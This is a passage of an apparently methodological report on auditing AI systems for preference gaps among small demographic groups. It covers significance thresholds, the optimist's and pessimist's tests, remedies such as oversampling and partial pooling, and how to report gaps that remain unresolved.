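The smallest unfair groups had significant results hardly more often than the fair groups did. For a group this small, a significant result is therefore weak evidence of a gap, and a non-significant result is almost no evidence against one.

Surprisingly, SAFER still helped the smallest groups. Penalising all differences reduced their average gap by 0.090 on the training data but by only 0.037 on new data, so more than half of the apparent improvement was noise. SAFER reduced the gap by 0.098 on the training data and 0.071 on new data, at a similar log loss. This is probably because all the unfair groups had the same gap, so corrections for the large groups also helped the small ones. A small group whose preferences differ from everyone else's would not benefit from those corrections.

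### Who bears the burden of proof

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can remain below the threshold, in which case SAFER withholds most of the correction. Requiring significance thus gives the least protection to the groups with the least data, which are often minorities. Acting on raw differences instead produces false positives. An auditor who flagged every gap above 0.10 in 120 cells of nine people each would expect about 17 flags even if no true gap existed.

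Himmelreich and colleagues argue that this is partly a moral question about the burden of proof. One of their requirements, minimal justice, is that the standard of fairness should be no lower for disadvantaged groups than for others. They criticise a proposal by Kearns and colleagues that sets a limit on each group's disparity multiplied by its share of the data. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1 per cent of the data has no protection, because even a disparity of 100 percentage points would pass.

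A measure should also not reward people for collecting less data. The proposal by Kearns and colleagues fails this requirement too, since a model can pass just because the data contain few members of a badly served group. The significant excess has a similar weakness, because a smaller survey widens the intervals and lowers the score.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests that apply the same absolute standard to every group. The optimist's test assumes that a model is good enough for a group until the data show otherwise. The pessimist's test assumes that it is not good enough until the data show that it is. For accuracy m in a group of n people, the optimist uses the upper end and the pessimist the lower end of

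m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

The model's score is the lowest such value over all groups. The optimist's test may discourage data collection, because an auditor can't reject a model for a group she has little data on. In an experiment on well-known fairness datasets, both scores tended to rise with more training data. This is only partly reassuring, because more training data also improves the models. Once a model is trained, a smaller audit still tends to raise the optimist's score.

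Neither test works well for the 120 cells. Suppose the tolerance for a preference gap is 0.10 and each cell has 20 respondents. If the true gap in a cell is 0.15, the optimist's test will miss it 72 per cent of the time. If a system has no gap in any cell, the pessimist's test will clear it in only about a third of the cells, so the system would almost never pass in all 120.

The choice between the tests should depend on how the result will be used. Weak evidence is enough if a flag leads only to a larger survey, but retraining in response to a false alarm can do harm. Suppose a developer shifts the system's average by the whole observed gap. The remaining gap then equals the error in the estimate, so the shift reduces the squared gap on average only if the true gap is larger than the standard error. For a group of 50, the standard error is 0.033, about half the observed gap needed for significance.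 Requiring significance therefore blocks some corrections that would help on average, while correcting every observed gap makes things worse on average for groups whose true gap is smaller than the standard error.

If the system gives everyone the same answers, even a justified correction towards one group's preferences may move those answers away from what other groups prefer. A developer could avoid this by tailoring answers to each group, but the system would then have to know or guess which group each user belongs to.

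### Remedies and their costs

The table shows the possible remedies applied to a cell of 20 people. The minimum detectable gap for that cell is 0.13, or 0.20 after correcting for 60 tests.

| Remedy | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling to 200 people | Minimum detectable gap falls to 0.06 | Finding members of rare groups |
| Merging the four education levels | About 80 people, minimum detectable gap 0.08 | Can hide a gap in one level |
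| Testing 3 chosen groups instead of 60 | Corrected minimum detectable gap falls to 0.15 | Other groups remain untested |
| Partial pooling | Smaller errors on average | Makes an unusual group look ordinary |
| Evidence about how the system was built | Requires no respondents | Does not measure the gap |

Oversampling is the only remedy in the table that adds information about the group's own opinions. The women in the first example make up 0.09 per cent of the population, so an auditor without a list of them would have to screen about 220,000 people to find 200. Oversampling also makes the overall average less precise. If half of a sample comes from a group that makes up 7 per cent of the population, the weighted average is only as precise as the average from a simple random sample 43 per cent smaller.

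Merging cells works if their members have similar opinions. If one of four equally large education groups has a gap of 0.13 and the others have none, the merged gap is about 0.03, too small to detect with 80 people. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which compares people's safety ratings of AI-generated images, keeps the cells separate at first. It crosses two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups, calculates the correlation between each pair of combinations, and then averages over all the combinations that share an attribute. The averages are steadier than the separate correlations, and readers can still see which combinations differ. Correlations with other raters were generally lower for Black raters.

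Auditors can also supplement scarce human answers with a model's predictions. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) combines such predictions with 40 human-labelled items in each of 72 tasks. The human labels are used to correct errors in the predictions, but with so few labels, a common refinement called power tuning underestimated the remaining uncertainty and produced intervals that were too narrow. In a preference audit, the predictions might also share the audited system's leanings, and a correction based on 20 people would be too noisy to remove those leanings reliably.

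When a group is too small for any test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends evidence about the decision procedure, such as which features it uses, how group membership could affect the outcome, and documented practice. For a language model, an auditor could check whether members of the group helped judge the answers used to train it. The auditor could also change the user's stated identity in otherwise identical prompts and measure the effect over as many answers as desired. The second check would show whether the model treats the group differently, but not whether its answers match what the group wants.

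### Reporting a gap as unresolved

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also recommends treating a group without a significant gap as unresolved and reporting its raw gap, interval, size and minimum detectable difference. An auditor who has set a tolerance for the gap can make this rule more precise by running both the optimist's and the pessimist's test. The gap is too large if its 90 per cent interval lies entirely above the tolerance, acceptable if the interval lies entirely between minus and plus the tolerance, and unresolved otherwise. The interval is 90 per cent because each test is one-sided at 5 per cent. The table uses the audit's standard errors and a tolerance of 0.10.

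| Respondents | Observed gap | 90 per cent interval | True gap needed for 80 per cent power to show an excess | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.146 to 0.254 | 0.18 | Too large |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.025 to 0.095 | 0.15 | Acceptable |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.006 to 0.114 | 0.18 | Unresolved |
| 9 | 0.00 | −0.113 to 0.113 | 0.27 | Unresolved |

The observed gap of exactly zero in the last row does not show that the system serves those nine people well. The auditor should calculate power from a gap that would matter, not from the observed one. Power based on the observed gap only restates the p-value. For example, a result exactly at the 5 per cent threshold always appears to have about 50 per cent power.

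A developer could treat "unresolved" as a reason to do nothing, so the report should also state what data would resolve the question. Suppose the true gap for people over 55 is 0.06 and the auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of showing that it is within 0.10. She needs a standard error of just under 0.0161. With 100 questions, no number of respondents would be enough, because questions, wordings and output sampling alone produce a standard error slightly above that. With 1,000 questions, about 185 respondents would be enough.
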